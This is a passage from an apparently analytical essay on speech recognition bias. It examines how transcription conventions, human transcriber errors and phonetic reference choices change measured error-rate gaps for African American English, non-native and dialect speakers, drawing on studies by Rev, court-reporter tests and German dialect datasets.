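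McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) report in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* that the three kinds together covered just under 30% of the differences. The rest must include misheard words, typing errors and style choices that the tests did not cover.

Whisper's transcripts differed from the others mostly in how verbatim they were. Whisper deleted more words than Rev's recogniser, which suggests that it learned from more heavily edited text. Rev's recogniser was trained on the work of Rev's human transcribers, and its transcripts were closest to theirs. Heuser and colleagues conclude that a recogniser reproduces the habits of the people who transcribed its training data.

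They suspect that those habits include standardising AAE, because grammar made up a particularly high share of the differences between Rev's recogniser and CORAAL's transcript. Under Rev's style guide, transcribers should "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who considers "he working" a mistake could follow that instruction by correcting it. But grammar also made up a high share of the differences between Rev's recogniser and Rev's own transcribers, whose texts were the most alike. A high share of a small number of differences may be few corrections, so this part of the evidence is weak.

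The study also included only AAE. If transcribers disagreed just as much about white Californians' speech, the choice of reference would raise or lower both groups' error rates together and leave the gap unchanged.

### Accepting either version

Several of the same researchers, who work for Rev, tried a reference that does not favour one transcription style. McNamara and colleagues used 16 hours of American podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls, whose speakers came from many countries and included L1 and L2 speakers of English. They combined a verbatim and an edited transcript of each recording into a reference that accepted either version wherever the two differed. The table gives results for OpenAI's transcription service, probably a version of Whisper large-v3, and for Rev's recogniser in its verbatim setting. The last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

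| Recogniser | Reference | WER, US podcasts | WER, international calls | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Verbatim | 11.2% | 13.1% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | Edited | 9.6% | 6.4% | −3.2 |
| OpenAI | Either | 5.5% | 4.5% | −1.0 |
| Rev | Verbatim | 8.0% | 7.7% | −0.3 |
| Rev | Edited | 12.3% | 14.6% | 2.2 |
| Rev | Either | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.9 |

OpenAI's service looks worse on the international speakers when scored against a verbatim reference and better when scored against an edited one. Rev's recogniser shows the reverse. The two collections also differ in topic and sound quality, so none of these differences can be attributed to accent alone. But the table shows that the choice of convention can reverse a difference of two or three points. This could affect any audit that takes its two groups from separately transcribed collections.

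Normalisation rules only partly solved the problem. Removing fillers, stutters, repeated words and phrases such as "you know" lowered OpenAI's WER on the podcasts from 11.2% to 9.2% against the verbatim reference, but accepting either version of the transcript gave 5.5%. The combined reference is biased towards lower WERs, however. Accepting more answers should never raise the WER, and a human transcription mistake goes uncounted whenever the recogniser makes the same one. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) accepts valid alternative spellings and reports a lower error rate for every model and language, so the same caution applies.

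### Errors in the human text

Transcribers can also get the words wrong. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters, who write the official record of trials and must show 95% or 98% accuracy to be certified. According to a post of the same name by Jones and Kalbfeld, nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, such as "he a delivery man". Twenty-seven Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice and had ten seconds to write it down.

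On average, the court reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences correctly. In 31% of cases, their errors changed who did what, when or where. For example, "He don't eat meat" became "He's bindling me", and "he a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". The reporters paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly, although the post also gives an inconsistent failure rate of 77%. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. All of the reporters said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court.

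The test was harder than running speech in one respect, because the researchers chose isolated sentences for their AAE features. The reporters also did not transcribe comparable sentences in Mainstream US English. The 95% standard is therefore a loose benchmark, and the study does not measure a gap the way an audit of two matched groups would.

Reference transcripts as inaccurate as these could have a large effect on measured gaps. A perfect recogniser scored against them would appear to get about 17% of AAE speakers' words wrong, compared with 5% if the transcripts just met the certification standard. That is a gap of 12 points even though the recogniser made no errors. Research references are usually much better, since transcribers can replay the audio, and CORAAL's went through several rounds of correction. The risk is greater for training transcripts that nobody has checked.

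Human errors can also hide a gap. If the transcriber and the recogniser both turn "he working" into "he's working", the score shows no error. References made by correcting a recogniser's output are especially prone to this, because reading a transcript influences what a listener hears. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, made their references this way for a study of young men from Bradford and Leicester, and found that several of the recogniser's mistakes had survived their first rounds of checking.

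### Accepting other pronunciations

Reference transcripts cause a similar problem for models that output phonetic symbols. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* had no hand-made phonetic transcripts, so it used software to convert the written words into standard pronunciations. If someone pronounces a word differently and the model transcribes the sounds correctly, the transcription still counts as an error.

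To allow for this, they added a "soft" phoneme error rate, which does not count substitutions between sounds they had classed as equivalent, such as a strongly breathed *p* and a plain one. They tested two models, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on voice commands read by Americans from six regions and by non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia, labelled "Latino" and "Asian" in the dataset. They also used the CORAAL interviews. The table shows gaps in percentage points, where a positive figure means more errors for the group named first.

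| Comparison | ZIPA, standard | ZIPA, soft | WhisperIPA, standard | WhisperIPA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino and western US | 6.9 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Asian and western US | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Women and men, voice commands | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Women and men, CORAAL | −2.5 | −1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The paper concludes that the gaps persist, since the soft measure left the order of the groups largely unchanged. They do persist, but every gap between either of the two non-native groups and an American region also shrank by between a third and almost a half. None of the gender gaps in the table was significant under either measure.

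The reduction only roughly indicates how much of the accent gap came from the references. The soft measure misses some real mistakes because, for English, it treats *k* and *g* as interchangeable, so recognising "bag" as "back" doesn't count as an error. It also penalises any legitimate pronunciation missing from its lists.

### The size of the effect

Koenecke's audit allows a rough estimate of how much standardising AAE grammar could add to the WER. The 150 snippets that a linguist tagged for AAE features averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar, or one grammatical feature in about 94 words. If the recognisers had standardised every grammatical feature and each change had caused one error, this would have added about 1 point to the WER, or 2 points at two errors each, compared with a gap of 16 points. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions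 to ASR Bias in African American English* reports a penalty of 10 to 14 points for a missing "is" or "are", which is compatible with this estimate because the penalty applies only to the utterances that lack the verb.

Differences in how literally transcribers write down speech could matter more. The Black and white speakers in Koenecke's study came from two projects, each with its own transcribers, and the normalisation rules removed fillers but not repeated words. If the projects' conventions differed enough to change the WER by 5 points, as the choice of reference did in Heuser's study, scoring would account for about a third of the gap. Nobody has shown that the conventions differed that much. An effect that large is also less likely because the WER was still about twice as high for Black speakers on the 206 phrases for which Black and white speakers had identical transcripts.

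Transcription and scoring conventions could explain about a fifth of the errors in the recordings from Bradford and Leicester. Harrington and colleagues judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the speaker's meaning. The other 11.5%, which kept it, make up about 7% of all errors. Deletions where the speaker hesitated or repeated something add about 11%, and insertions, mostly small grammatical words, add 4%. The judgements about meaning are subjective, but most of the errors in these recordings would count under any convention.

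German dialects provide a harder test, because they differ from the standard in grammar and vocabulary as well as sound. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) presents four hours of children's stories read by professional speakers in dialects of Bavaria and transcribed in both dialect spelling and Standard German. Whisper large-v3 usually produced output close to Standard German. Even when scored against the Standard German transcripts, it had a WER of 31% on the dialect stories, compared with 9% on similar stories read in Standard German.

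Some of the counted errors were acceptable German. Where the reference had "Mathildas Geldstück" (Mathilda's coin), Whisper kept the dialect phrasing, "der Mathilda ihr Geldstück", which is fine in informal speech. The team checked a sample word by word. Among words that both transcripts spelled alike, 10% of Whisper's versions were wrong and 4% were valid alternatives. Among words that differed only in pronunciation or endings, the figures were 20% and 5%. These two groups cover about nine tenths of the words, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the mismatches were not errors. Removing that share from the 31% error rate would cut the gap from 22 points to about 15, assuming the Standard German score contained no such cases.

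Conventions matter much less for gender, because women and men who speak the same variety share most of its grammar and transcribers normally apply the same rules to both. However, Adda-Decker and Lamel found more fillers and repetitions in men's speech, and the men in Koenecke's tagged snippets used more AAE features than the women (0.13 per word against 0.096). Both differences would raise men's WER when a recogniser tidies speech and the reference does not, so scoring is a poor explanation for audits in which women fare worse.

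The effect on men is probably small too. Removing fillers, stutters and repeated words changed OpenAI's WER on the podcasts by about 1.6 points. If men produced twice as many of these as women, the resulting gap would be about 1 point.

### Transcripts as training data

A recogniser's architecture, as well as its training transcripts, can affect how much it tidies speech. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter, using a verbatim reference and one without the repetitions. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary, which both have decoders, had lower WERs against the tidied reference (16.1% and 13.9%) than against the verbatim one (25.0% and 22.0%). A CTC model from NVIDIA had the opposite pattern, with 27.4% against the tidied reference and 17.2% against the verbatim one, although NVIDIA had trained both models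 mostly on the same data. A model with a decoder can leave out a repeated syllable, whereas a CTC model follows the sound more closely.

Transcripts do have some influence of their own. Blaschke and colleagues tested a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Swiss German with a mixture of standard and dialect transcripts. On Swabian, the one related dialect in their data, the fine-tuned model had a character error rate against the dialect spelling 6 points lower than the original model's, but its output was worse on nearly everything else.

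Whether tidying a speaker's words is a fault depends on how the text will be used. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) argues that standardised text suits a voice assistant, which has to turn the words into a command, but erases the social meaning of the speaker's choices in a transcript for human readers.

If representation means hours, speakers and range of voices, biased transcripts are a separate problem. If a collection had equal hours of AAE and Mainstream US English, but its transcribers wrote "he is working" every time an AAE speaker said "he working", a recogniser trained on it would learn to insert the verb. Equal representation would not remove these errors, so by the working definition they count against unequal representation as the main cause. They are still a training-data problem, which developers could fix by transcribing their existing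 recordings again. Having few AAE speakers has a similar effect on the transcripts, because it also makes "he working" rare.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by training the same recogniser twice on the same African American English recordings, once with verbatim transcripts and once with standardised ones, and scoring both versions against both kinds of transcript.
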